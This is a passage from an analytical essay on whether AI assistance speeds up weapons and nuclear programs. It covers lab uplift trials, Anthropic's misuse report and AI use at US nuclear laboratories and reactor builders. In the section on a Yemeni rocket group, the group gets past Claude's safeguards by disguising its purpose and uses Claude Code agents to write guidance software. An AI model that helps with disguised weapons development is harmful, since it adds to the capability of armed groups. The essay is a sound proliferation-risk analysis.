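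This is good evidence that bad advice held back the AI group, but it doesn't explain why the internet group, which had no AI advice, also mostly failed. Both groups found the task hard, and the AI group avoided some ordinary mistakes but made others because of the AI's advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect future trials to find more uplift.

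Mak also helped write *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak 2026), which argues that lab inexperience offers weak protection because the simplest route to misusing biology needs only foundational skills. She was not neutral on the question, but the counts from the notebooks do not depend on her view. The argument about simple routes is also specific to biology, since making fissile material takes more than foundational laboratory skills.

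### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos laboratory has also tested AI coaching, though again in biology. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried a common three-day procedure that makes bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet.

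On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test then confirmed the product for three people in the AI group and two in the other.

With groups this small, luck could easily produce these results. If AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to finish on the first attempt anyway, at least three of those four would be in the AI group about 26% of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with uplift.

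The researchers' first design, which failed, used a version of ChatGPT that could see through a camera and talk. They had expected untrained people to prefer a live coach to written instructions, but the volunteers found it distracting and generally went back to reading text. Some complained that it interrupted them with questions or that the camera was hard to set up. It also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. The text model seemed to fix that problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

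The interface was an early one, and better cameras and newer models may have made it much less annoying. The red button problem matters more for a weapons program. A general model has been trained on many manuals for common equipment, but a secret program will have modified, improvised or smuggled machines that may match no manual. A coach there would have to examine the actual machine and indicate when it did not recognize it.

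### Why people do better on a screen

AI makes a much larger difference when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard questions and programming tasks, some with a 13-hour time limit, to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and a little over 17% for people with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

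Human experts without AI were scored on four of the eight sets of tasks, and beginners with AI beat them on three. AI models working alone often did better than beginners with AI. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49%, the experts 33% and the beginners with AI 25%. So beginners can lose about half of what a model could have given them before they touch any equipment.

Hong and colleagues suggest why even more of the benefit is lost in lab work. Experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language and include the relevant facts. A beginner whose experiment has failed has to notice which facts matter, describe them, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Four in ten people in Hong's AI group never uploaded a picture, although that might have been the easiest way to show what had gone wrong. But more use of AI did not predict more success, so it isn't clear that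 telling people to use it more would have helped.

Tests also give partial credit, while a laboratory procedure may work only if every step does. Someone with a 60% chance of getting each of six steps right has less than a 5% chance of getting all six right. A model can therefore improve people's performance on every step while most of them still fail to complete the procedure.

The gap extends beyond beginners and biology. A review of AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), describes a 2025 study in which AI systems planned and ran work on their own with atomic-force microscopes, which map surfaces at a very small scale. The systems' scores on questions about the subject did not reliably predict how competently they did the work. Working scientists seem to notice something similar. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports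 on a survey of the field by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory.

AI's advantage in Zhang and colleagues' study disappeared in one long virology task, where the researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that held the key method. People with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. The researchers think this happened because participants only had to read the method, not search for it. This is only one task, and its result is harder to interpret because the instructions accidentally left something out and the models sometimes refused to help. But if much of AI's benefit comes from finding the right document, it will do less for a state program that already has the document.

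### Borrowed skill and learned skill

The strongest evidence that AI can pass on know-how comes from offices. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer support workers who used an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant helped novices most, apparently by spreading good workers' practices to them. MindLounge's *Who does AI help more* (2026), a popular review of this research, also reports cases from later experiments in which AI helped strong workers and hurt weak ones.

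The assistant learned from records of conversations, so it picked up habits that the best workers might have struggled to explain. This worked because almost everything a support worker does by chat is recorded. A machinist's work leaves a drawing, a finished part and perhaps a few measurements, but most of the skill lies in how the machinist gets from the drawing to the part. Before an AI system could copy good machinists, a program would need to have some and to record the best of them in much more detail.

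AI can also help people do tasks slightly beyond their training. *Task Expansion with Generative AI* (Brosch, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 673 final-year computing apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. On tasks beyond the curriculum, AI raised the apprentices' performance by 26 to 31 percentage points, and they understood the tasks no worse afterwards. The apprentices resemble a state's technicians more than Active Site's undergraduates do, because they had already trained in the field and were attempting more advanced work, but their tasks were all computer work.

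The skill may not last. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report giving 573 consultants data science problems outside their experience, with or without ChatGPT. The consultants with ChatGPT did better than those without it, though not as well as data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than people who had never used it.

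A program's managers may not care whether staff learn anything, provided the AI keeps running. That seems reasonable for desk work but is riskier in a workshop, where a technician has to notice a strange sound or a poor surface without stopping to ask. If AI gets staff through a job without teaching them to notice such problems, it has raised output without passing on much skill.

### What newer models change

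All the models in the Active Site trial are more than a year old, and four newer ones came out during the trial. No one seems to have published a comparable hands-on trial with models from the second half of 2026, so the evidence about those models is indirect.

Newer models are better at helping people with software. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had people use one of two Anthropic models to make a program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot with a single task, and the computer could measure every attempt, which is rarely possible in physical work.

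AI has had more trouble with laboratory judgment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) of Gamow Labs took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge but hadn't used it. The grading was based on what the laboratory actually decided, so it may have penalized some sensible alternatives. Even so, the weakness is in choosing experiments, where AI could save a struggling program the most time.

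Newer models still make mistakes that a beginner would miss. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested recent models on planning DNA work and found that failed plans typically read as complete and well reasoned, with errors that only someone who already knows the work would see. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that models do comparatively badly on laboratory questions that call for tacit knowledge or a feel for what an expert would try first. Rodriguez and colleagues may be right that the 2025 mistakes are gone, but rarer mistakes are not necessarily easier to catch, and people check less when a tool is usually right.

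Machines could do the handling instead, which would avoid having to coach unskilled people through it. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents plan experiments and run the instruments. The person who orders an experiment needs much less skill than before, but people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and fixed some of its breakdowns. The people who set up and maintain the machines now need the expertise, and a state short of technicians would be short of them too.

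### From beginners to a state's engineers

A state's engineers are better placed to use AI than these volunteers were. They know enough to ask precise questions and to reject some of the wrong answers. They have years to learn how to use a model, while Active Site's volunteers had four hours of instruction before they started. They also work in teams, with colleagues who can check an AI system's advice against their own experience. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR, similarly says that it may underestimate what AI can do in the world, because users may be slow to learn and others can take months to build useful tools around a new model.

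Trained engineers can already do a lot without AI. An explanation of the basics helps an undergraduate who has never held a pipette, but an experienced technician does not need it. The technician needs help with unusual problems, where models have less information to draw on and the trials provide the least evidence.

Slow feedback makes the difference larger. In the Active Site trial, people working on the DNA task could send off samples every day and get results within 24 hours. The laboratory kept them supplied, so a beginner who followed bad advice lost some days and tried again. A fault in an enrichment plant may take months to appear and may destroy parts that the program cannot easily replace.

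The more harm a failure does, the more reliable the advice has to be. Suppose a good suggestion saves a team one week and a bad one wastes one week. Following the AI then saves time overall if it is right more than half the time. If a bad suggestion wastes ten weeks, the AI has to be right more than about 91% of the time, unless the team can spot the bad suggestions before acting on them. Beginners are poor at this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with AI who said they were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45% of the time, though the questions were difficult. Experienced engineers should do better, so a model that is useful to a competent program could still be dangerous for a weak one to follow.

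The pooled estimate from the Active Site trial gives a rough idea of how AI could change the time a project takes. If a team has the same chance of success in each round of work and starts again after every failure, the average number of rounds is 1 divided by that chance. Multiplying that chance by 1.42, as the pooled estimate suggests, would cut the average by 30%. At the ends of the plausible range, AI would cut it by 62% or raise it by 35%. If each round takes a year, even a 30% cut would matter. But the estimate comes from beginners doing biology with old models, and the trial does not show that it applies to engineers building centrifuges. It is more useful as a check on claims that AI coaching must be either worthless or decisive.

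Results from biology may also overstate how much coaching would matter in a nuclear program. Romero-Severson and colleagues chose biology partly because skill is often the main barrier there, whereas governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material. Better coaching could remove the main obstacle for a beginner in a well-stocked laboratory. In a nuclear program, it would help people make and handle fissile material but would not supply the plant, the parts or the feedstock.

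On this evidence, I expect AI coaching to be most useful for staff moving into work close to what they already do, such as a competent machinist learning a new material. The trials give much less reason to expect that it could turn untrained recruits into a workforce for an enrichment plant. An important experiment is still missing, in which experienced teams would work for months on a problem that none of them has solved before. The METR commentary calls for such trials but warns that experts are harder to recruit than students, and that success is harder to define when the task is new. Until someone runs one, most of what we know about how experienced people perform with AI will come from cases of real use, which have no control group.

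## A weapons workshop in Yemen that used AI in place of software engineers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such case in northern Yemen. The report covers people whom the company caught using its Claude models for harmful purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. The group in Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers, and a third missile in several versions.

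The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human engineers to develop guidance software. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic compares this to a lead engineer delegating work on a small team. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group got others through by disguising its purpose.

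The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the members returned to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation tools that run offline without Claude.

Anthropic did not name the group. El Deeb (2026), reporting for the Associated Press in *Users in Houthi-held Yemen tried to develop advanced weapons with AI*, noted that Iran-backed Houthi rebels control the area. Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told her it was "unreasonable and illogical" that they would rely on open sources for weapons, and said they had built up their own production capabilities during the war. He had an obvious reason to play down the story, but the Houthis do make weapons, and a group with access to their workshops would have started far ahead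 of a few amateurs.

### What the group already had

Claude wrote software, reviewed the code, and helped work out why the test failed. The group still needed a rocket, a launch site, and people to build and fire the rocket. Someone in the group also had to decide what software the rocket needed and divide the work into pieces that an AI agent could do.

The report covers four cases in which people used Claude to develop weapons. Anthropic writes that in all of them, the software was for equipment that the users could already get and knew how to work with. This is the best evidence that AI was adding to an existing capability, but it is a general remark about four very different groups, and Anthropic concedes that it could see only part of the Yemeni program. The remark could also be true of a workshop with a real shortage of software engineers, since people can know a lot about rockets and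 little about programming them.

If the group was working for the Houthis, it may have lacked guidance systems that did not come from Iran. *Looking West*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes missiles and unmanned vehicles as the Houthis' top priority and supplies that do not depend on Iran as a key objective. In Fortune's *Red Sea Houthis launch sea drones attack ships after final warning* (2024), missile expert Fabian Hinz said workers in Yemen probably assembled most of the Houthis' explosive boats, but often with Iranian components such as computerized guidance systems.

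Hinz was talking about boats, and guidance systems include hardware as well as software. Still, his description suggests a workshop that could assemble a weapon but got some of its most sophisticated parts from abroad. If so, Claude may have taken the place of a foreign supplier as much as of engineers the group could not hire locally. This would matter for nuclear programs too, because many have depended on foreign help that other governments could cut off.

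### Did AI replace a profession?

Akash Shah argues that a non-state group in Yemen used a commercial AI agent instead of an engineering team, hoping to make its ballistic missiles more accurate and extend their range. He calls the case the first of its size on public record in *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. The security technologist Bruce Schneier drew a similar lesson in *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026). He wrote that AI systems "democratize expertise and capability" and told readers to expect more such cases.

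Anthropic's report supports Shah's claim that AI replaced engineers, but better accuracy and range were only the group's goals. The only test Anthropic describes, of a guided rocket, apparently failed, so nobody has shown that AI improved the accuracy or range of any of the group's missiles.

It is also unclear how much of this the group could have done without AI. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's post, argued that a group of second-year undergraduates could manage a comparable guidance project and that plenty of free code already exists. A blog comment is weak evidence, and student rockets differ from missiles, but he is right to consider the alternative. If the group could not find programmers, AI may have been the only way to get the software written. AI would have mattered less if the group could have hired two programmers, since it would then have only saved some money and perhaps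 made the project easier to keep secret.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, has tested whether models can do this kind of work. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the team had models write guidance software for simulated drones without human help. On one group of tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 80% of attempts at the easiest setting but 20% across all nine settings. No model reliably solved the hardest settings, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in less than 1% of attempts overall.

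These results make it plausible that AI did a software engineer's work in Yemen, at least on easier problems. They also show that performance depends heavily on the model, and Anthropic lists Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which vary widely in ability, as the ones involved in its misuse cases. The researchers regard their scores as a lower bound on what a motivated team could achieve, because such a team would have internet access, existing code to build on and people to correct the model's mistakes. However, they did not compare people working with and without AI. They also tested only in simulation, and they write that nothing substitutes for testing real hardware when a weapon has to work reliably.

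The failed launch is only weak evidence that AI did not solve the group's problems, since even Livermore's first two nuclear tests failed. It is unclear whether the Yemeni rocket failed because of bad software, bad hardware or a mistake on launch day. Claude did the job badly if the software was at fault, but even good software could not have made up for faulty hardware.

The group's use of one copy of Claude to check another also deserves some skepticism. It is better than no review, and many programs have suffered from having none. But two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, and a copy without access to the rocket itself cannot catch errors in how someone described it. The launch was a more independent check, and the group was evidently willing to act on the result. Some better-funded programs have failed to do that.

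AI seems to have done the work of software engineers the workshop lacked, complementing the skills it already had. How much this helped depends on whether software was the main thing limiting the workshop, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

### Where the product was software or paperwork

The other development cases in Anthropic's report involve people who were less obviously short of specialists. A freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose their own targets. Shah treats this as a second example of a group making up for missing experts, but the team's members could probably already program. Anthropic describes the team as small and specialized, with ties to a regional university, and it used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. AI seems to have let the team take on a larger project than a group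 of its size could otherwise have handled.

Two of the Chinese cases involved the defense industry directly. In one, a person probably associated with a manufacturer used Claude to draft a technical specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. After each draft, the user told Claude to act as a hostile expert reviewer, then revised the proposal. Anthropic believes this shortened the writing and the review. In the other, a defense researcher built software for planning attacks on radars and air defenses. The report's two remaining weapons cases, a Chinese writer of intelligence briefings and a Russian purchasing office, involved research and paperwork rather than building anything.

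In a case from Mali, the whole product was software. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that one subscriber used Claude to do the engineering for a surveillance platform. Anthropic believes the subscriber was a consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system monitored about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. It ran on local AI models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

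| Case | What the people already had | What Claude supplied | Furthest result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket group, Yemen | Rocket hardware and some expertise | Programming, code review, failure analysis | One test launch, apparently failed |
| Drone team, Russia | A specialized team and electronics | Programming | Tests in simulation, with code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Anti-torpedo project, China | Probable ties to a defense manufacturer | Drafting, criticism and some programming | A long technical proposal |
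| Air defense project, China | Defense research experience | Programming | Twelve versions of a planning program |
| Surveillance consultant, Mali | Probable ties to state intelligence | Most of the engineering work | A system in use |

Of the five, only the Malian consultant delivered something that Anthropic says went into use. The consultant needed access to the phone networks, which an intelligence service is well placed to get, but did not have to manufacture anything. The Yemeni group may have had equally good software and still had most of its work left to do.

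Another example comes from North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* covers an earlier Anthropic report on North Koreans who posed as remote programmers for American companies. Claude helped them do tasks for which they lacked the skills. This is a clear case of AI substituting for skill, but it helped North Korea's weapons programs, to which Anthropic linked the earnings, only by bringing in money.

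We can't tell from these cases how often AI helps a weapons project. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical misuse. It could see what people typed into Claude but not much of what they did in their workshops, and it had no similar groups without AI to compare them with. Such a report would probably leave out people who asked Claude for help, got nowhere and gave up, which makes AI look more useful to weapons projects than it is. It would probably also leave out a careful team that used a model on its own computers, which could make AI look less useful than it is.

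### How far a rocket resembles a nuclear program

Building a rocket is a much easier test of AI assistance than building a nuclear weapon. The Yemeni group could launch a rocket, watch it fail and start looking for the reason the same day. At least some of the rocket's electronics were ordinary commercial parts. Most importantly, a rocket needs no fissile material, so the group could test one without first building an industry.

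Hardware seems to have mattered even in this case. The group had Claude's help with all three of its projects, but Anthropic reports a test of only the guided rocket. A missile that flies 2,000 kilometers needs far more than guidance software, and Claude could not manufacture the rest. The other two projects may also have gone untested because they started later, but either way, the group's stated ambitions are not a good measure of what AI had enabled it to do.

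States have also built missiles under conditions in which their nuclear programs failed, as Kampani pointed out about Iraq. So even if the Yemeni group had succeeded, that would not show that a similar group could build a nuclear weapon with AI.

Slower testing makes a good AI troubleshooter more valuable to a nuclear program, but it might also make one harder to get. As an invented example, suppose a rocket team and an enrichment team each need 20 rounds of building and testing to fix a component. A round takes the rocket team one week and the enrichment team three months. If AI diagnoses failures well enough to halve the number of rounds, it saves the rocket team 10 weeks and the enrichment team two and a half years. But the enrichment team can give its AI only four new results a year, while the rocket team can provide one every week, so the enrichment team's AI can make a wrong diagnosis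 that goes unnoticed for much longer.

The nearest nuclear equivalent to the Yemeni group would be a program that already has working machines and technicians but is short of programmers. AI could probably write much of the software it would need to control equipment, analyze measurements and run calculations. The Frontier Red Team expects AI to help states that have too few engineers or analysts, but thinks a lack of materials will still hold many of them back. The team leaves open whether AI can also help with the materials, which is the more important question for a nuclear program.

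## AI in established nuclear organizations

The workshop in Yemen used AI to make up for engineers it lacked. The US nuclear weapons laboratories already have the engineers, along with decades of test records and managers who have run weapons programs, so AI can only add to what they have. Companies that build civilian reactors are in a similar position and publish more about their work, so they provide the closest public test of using AI to plan nuclear projects.

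### What the weapons laboratories use AI for

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's o3 reasoning model was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network that the three US nuclear weapons laboratories share. The other two are Livermore and Sandia, and Sandia engineers most of the weapons' non-nuclear parts. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the NNSA, said the agency was using its computers and AI to analyze experimental data, design better experiments and improve how its facilities run.

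Staff took to the new tool quickly. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes an interview from Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* in which someone named Grider calls demand "immediately overwhelming" and describes surprise at how fast people became dependent on the tool. The scientists evidently find AI useful, but people can depend on a tool without finishing their projects any sooner.

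Sandia Lab News' *Early-career engineers leading an AI project for nuclear deterrence* (2026) gives the most concrete account of AI in production work. Three engineers, each with less than five years at Sandia, won NNSA funding for a set of tools. One would check the digital description of a part for missing values and formatting mistakes that slip through quality review and later delay manufacturing. Another would flag sensitive information before the design goes to the classification office, which would still do its normal review. The engineers also want AI to turn written documents into models of whole systems and check existing models.

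Any large manufacturer has problems like these. They slow Sandia down because it already has designers, a quality process and factories that need the drawings. A new program would have no such backlog to reduce. The article gives no figures for time or money saved, understandably, since the work will continue for the next couple of years.

Plans elsewhere in the system also involve a lot of paperwork, but they are still targets rather than results. Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the contractor that runs the Savannah River Site, a nuclear materials complex in South Carolina, expects AI to speed up purchasing (*SRNS Unleashes a New Age of AI-Accelerated Innovation at SRS*, 2026). The Department of Energy, the NNSA's parent, wants AI to draft safety analyses and work plans and to schedule experiments (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*,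 2026).

### A test vehicle in five months

In June 2026, the NNSA said that its laboratories had developed a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing" (NNSA, 2026). The vehicle carries instruments that measure the conditions a weapon would meet in flight, but is not itself a weapon. The laboratories designed, built and tested it between October 2025 and March 2026, according to Aerospace Testing International, and dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in May. At least one of the May tests used a half-scale version.

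The NNSA did not say what it was comparing the vehicle with. The trade publication 3Dnatives reports that the work took five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is about five times faster. It would be seven times faster only if the work normally took nearly three years.

Either way the time saving is large, but nobody has separated AI's share of it. The laboratories also used supercomputers and 3D printing, and a comparison with traditional manufacturing suggests that printing accounts for a good part of the saving. If printing alone had cut the work from 24 months to 8, AI and the supercomputers would have cut it from 8 months to 5, a factor of 1.6 instead of nearly 5. The 8-month figure is hypothetical, and AI's true share could be larger. Senior managers also pay more attention to a demonstration project than to routine work, and the team did not have to produce the vehicle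 in quantity.

Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, thinks the method matters more than the vehicle. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), he argues that the method could shorten the development of future systems. He writes that outsiders could not simply ask AI for the same thing, because the laboratories had a commercial model with safeguards configured for national security work, running on some of the most powerful computers ever built. Williams has reasons to promote the project and to reassure readers about it, but the resources he lists are real, and few states have them.

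The NNSA's biggest delays are in construction. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers more than $30 billion of major building projects. Between GAO's 2023 assessment and June 2025, cost overruns on these projects rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and delays, evidently summed across projects, rose from 9 years to 30. GAO attributes the increases to management, vendors and the cost of inputs. Another 12 projects did not yet have a firm budget or schedule. According to GAO's summary of the review, eight of these were on hold, undergoing design changes, facing design problems or having the resulting costs estimated.

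These figures show that an agency with some of the world's most experienced weapons designers can struggle with construction projects. They mostly predate the AI projects, so they are not evidence that AI failed.

### Keeping what retirees know

Established organizations also hope AI will preserve knowledge that would otherwise be lost when people retire. Mostly they are using it to make old records easier to search. The Department of Energy says that much of the country's historical nuclear information exists only in written notes, printed material or photographs. It wants AI to convert these into searchable data and link old drawings to the results of old tests. The reactor designer Westinghouse has an assistant called Bertha that can search 75 years of company documents. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon launched a similar assistant for American nuclear plants, developed with several industry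 bodies (World Nuclear News, *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, 2026).

Search tools are probably a real help to an organization so large that it has documents nobody can find. A new program has far fewer records of its own to search. But the tools cannot find what nobody recorded, as with Fogbank. A more promising idea for the future, from Sandia's engineers, is to keep a linked record of each part from its requirements through production and testing. Their successors could then see what happened to a part without finding the person who made it.

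The Nuclear Company, a reactor developer, advertises software that gives every project "one institutional memory" (*America’s nuclear infrastructure platform*). It has also hired veterans of the last American reactor project, two of them out of retirement (PM Global, *The Nuclear Company appoints three veterans to lead construction of new reactors*, 2025). The company evidently does not expect the software to replace these veterans.

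### AI as a planner of reactor construction

That last project was Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors that entered service in 2023 and 2024, years late and billions of dollars over budget. Builders abandoned two more AP1000s at V.C. Summer in South Carolina in 2017, after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy. Hinkley Point C in Britain, which uses a different design, is also far over budget.

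Alvarez & Marsal's *The New Nuclear Delivery Model* (2026) finds much the same problems at Vogtle and Hinkley Point: thousands of design changes, rework because of poor quality, supply disruptions, badly managed workforces, and managers who noticed problems too late. It concludes that the overruns were not, at root, caused by slow information that faster software would have fixed. That conclusion deserves some weight because it weakens the case for AI in nuclear construction that Alvarez & Marsal, a consultancy, is making.

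Westinghouse and Google have given the most detailed demonstration of AI planning. Building a reactor involves hundreds of thousands of separate tasks, and planners normally spend months listing them by hand. The companies' software generates the list from the three-dimensional design. It then simulates disruptions such as late deliveries and sick workers, and rearranges the remaining tasks around them. A person reviews and approves the changes. In November 2025 Westinghouse showed reporters the plan for one room, which had 345 tasks and would take about 160 days. *Can AI deliver nuclear on time and on budget?* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that rescheduling cut the estimated cost of the tasks from $3.8 million to about $2.8 million.

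That is a saving of about 26%. Construction makes up around 60% of the cost of an AP1000, so the same saving in every room would cut the cost of the whole plant by about 16%. A saving that large is doubtful, because the tasks in the demonstration were less than half a percent of the total, and rooms on a real site compete for the same cranes and electricians. Both cost figures are estimates, and Westinghouse did not show what an experienced human scheduler would have done with the same disruptions. In Google's *How Westinghouse is reenergizing nuclear power with — and for — AI*, the company says early pilots have shown "significant time and cost savings" but gives no numbers.

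The Nuclear Company is developing a rival system, the Nuclear Operating System (NOS), with the software company Palantir. It will pay Palantir about $100 million over five years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Palantir, TNC to develop AI for nuclear builds*. In its 2025 announcement, Palantir said NOS would track parts, show crews what they can work on that day, compare site sensor readings with the plan, and review regulatory documents. The Nuclear Company had earlier projected that automation and lessons from recent projects would together shorten timelines by 30% to 40%.

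Nobody can check these promises yet. Construction Owners' *Brookfield and The Nuclear Company Target VC Summer AP1000 Nuclear Project* reports that The Nuclear Company's joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield will manage the completion of the V.C. Summer reactors if it goes ahead. In October 2026, The Nuclear Company (2026) proposed a new site in Kentucky for up to six AP1000s, where it hopes to start construction in 2028. Results from a finished reactor there are unlikely before the 2030s.

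Compared with what went wrong before, AI planning looks useful but incomplete:

| Cause of past overruns | What AI planning could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete designs | Find gaps and conflicts before crews start work | Engineers have to settle the design |
| Late parts | Give early warning and suggest other work | Someone has to make the part |
| Rework | Catch mistakes sooner | Crews need the skill to avoid them |
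| Regulation | Draft and check documents | The regulator decides |

To address the parts problem, the US government has conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans to buy items with long delivery times for up to ten AP1000 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). These items include the 360-tonne steel vessel that holds the reactor core. A planner can tell the buyer to order a vessel early, but that only helps if the buyer can pay and a factory has room for the order.

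The design problem is also shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. Vogtle's builders started before the detailed design was finished, which helps explain why they had to change it so often. POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission renewed the AP1000's certification in October 2026, incorporating lessons from Vogtle. The next builders will start with a design tested in two working American reactors. They should do better even without AI, so a faster second project would not by itself show that the planning software worked.

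### What a planner needs

The accuracy of progress reports limits how well a planning system can work. Suppose a crew can start a job only when ten earlier tasks are finished, and each report that a task is finished has a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten tasks are really finished is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. About four times in ten, the software would send the crew to a job that was not ready. With reports that are 99% reliable, that would happen about one time in ten.

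Sensors can catch some false reports. A camera may show that a pipe is missing, but it won't always show that a weld is bad. Honest reports are harder to get where people fear punishment for bad news, as they often do under dictators. Even a large, law-bound agency can have trouble with its data. In December 2025, the Department of Energy's inspector general warned that the department needed more consistent data practices and clearer lines of authority for AI and cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk.

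Managers need the authority to act on the software's advice. The person who approves Westinghouse's revised schedule must be able to move crews, and on a large site those crews may work for several contractors. If software finds changes that would shorten a project by 20% but the manager can make only half of them, the project will be shortened by roughly 10%. The program manager in the Fogbank case also lacked sufficient authority.

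Crews are the hardest of these needs to meet quickly. Vogtle had about 9,000 workers, and The Nuclear Company expects each new reactor to employ up to 4,500 at peak. When nuclear electricians are unavailable, Westinghouse's software schedules other useful work for the remaining crews. This works well for a shortage of a few days, but if a country has hardly any nuclear electricians, the other crews eventually run out of work that does not depend on the wiring.

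### Do strong organizations gain the most?

Strong organizations may benefit more from AI than weak ones because they have usable records, managers who can change a plan, and people who can carry it out. They can also pay for computers and custom software, and their experts can reject bad advice. Google's account of its work with Westinghouse supports this argument. Google attributes much of the partnership's success to Westinghouse's "AI readiness", meaning the documents and secure computer systems the company had already assembled. If the argument is right, AI will widen the gap between good programs and bad ones.

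But strong organizations may also have the least to learn from AI. In the customer support study, novices gained most because the best workers already did what the AI suggested. The American laboratories already know how to run a weapons program, so AI would mostly save them months on work they would have finished anyway. The same model might let a program that is stuck for lack of a few specialists finish a task it otherwise never would.

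This reply works better for science than for construction. Delays at NNSA sites show that the agency still has a lot to learn about managing building projects. Reactor builders were badly out of practice too, since Vogtle's new units were the only reactors started and completed in the United States in more than three decades. An organization can be strong in one part of a nuclear program and weak in another, and where it is weak, it may not meet the conditions for AI to help.

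Strong organizations might also gain less from AI because of their procedures. Sandia's AI check adds to the classification review without replacing it, and a reactor builder who uses AI to write a license application in a week still has to wait for the regulator's answer. A secret program with no independent regulator could act on AI's advice sooner, but it would also be more likely to act on bad advice, because reviews catch some mistakes.

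Despite their procedures, the laboratories have adopted some AI quickly. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and in May a company representative brought the model to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards. By the end of August it was running on the classified network. Aires Tide also moved quickly. Formal organizations seem able to adopt AI fast for analysis and design, where a wrong answer does little harm until someone builds something from it. They will probably be slower when following the AI's advice would mean changing a building or a license.

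Established organizations will probably save the most hours with AI, because they have the most work it can speed up and the people to act on its advice. Those hours matter less to the spread of nuclear weapons because they are saved in countries that already have the bomb, as the United States has since 1945. A smaller saving could matter more in a state that has honest reporting and trained crews but lacks some specialists. Many of the states that tried and failed to build nuclear weapons were short of honest reporting as well as specialists.

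## Computers as a remedy for authoritarian management

A ruler who cannot trust his officials' reports has good reason to want a computer that checks them. Soviet scientists proposed something similar in the 1960s, a national computer network to manage the economy, and in the 2010s Chinese researchers built an AI system to spot corrupt officials. Neither project involved nuclear weapons. But a dictator who used AI to check on his weapons program would still struggle to get reliable information, because the people being checked would control much of it.

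### The Soviet network

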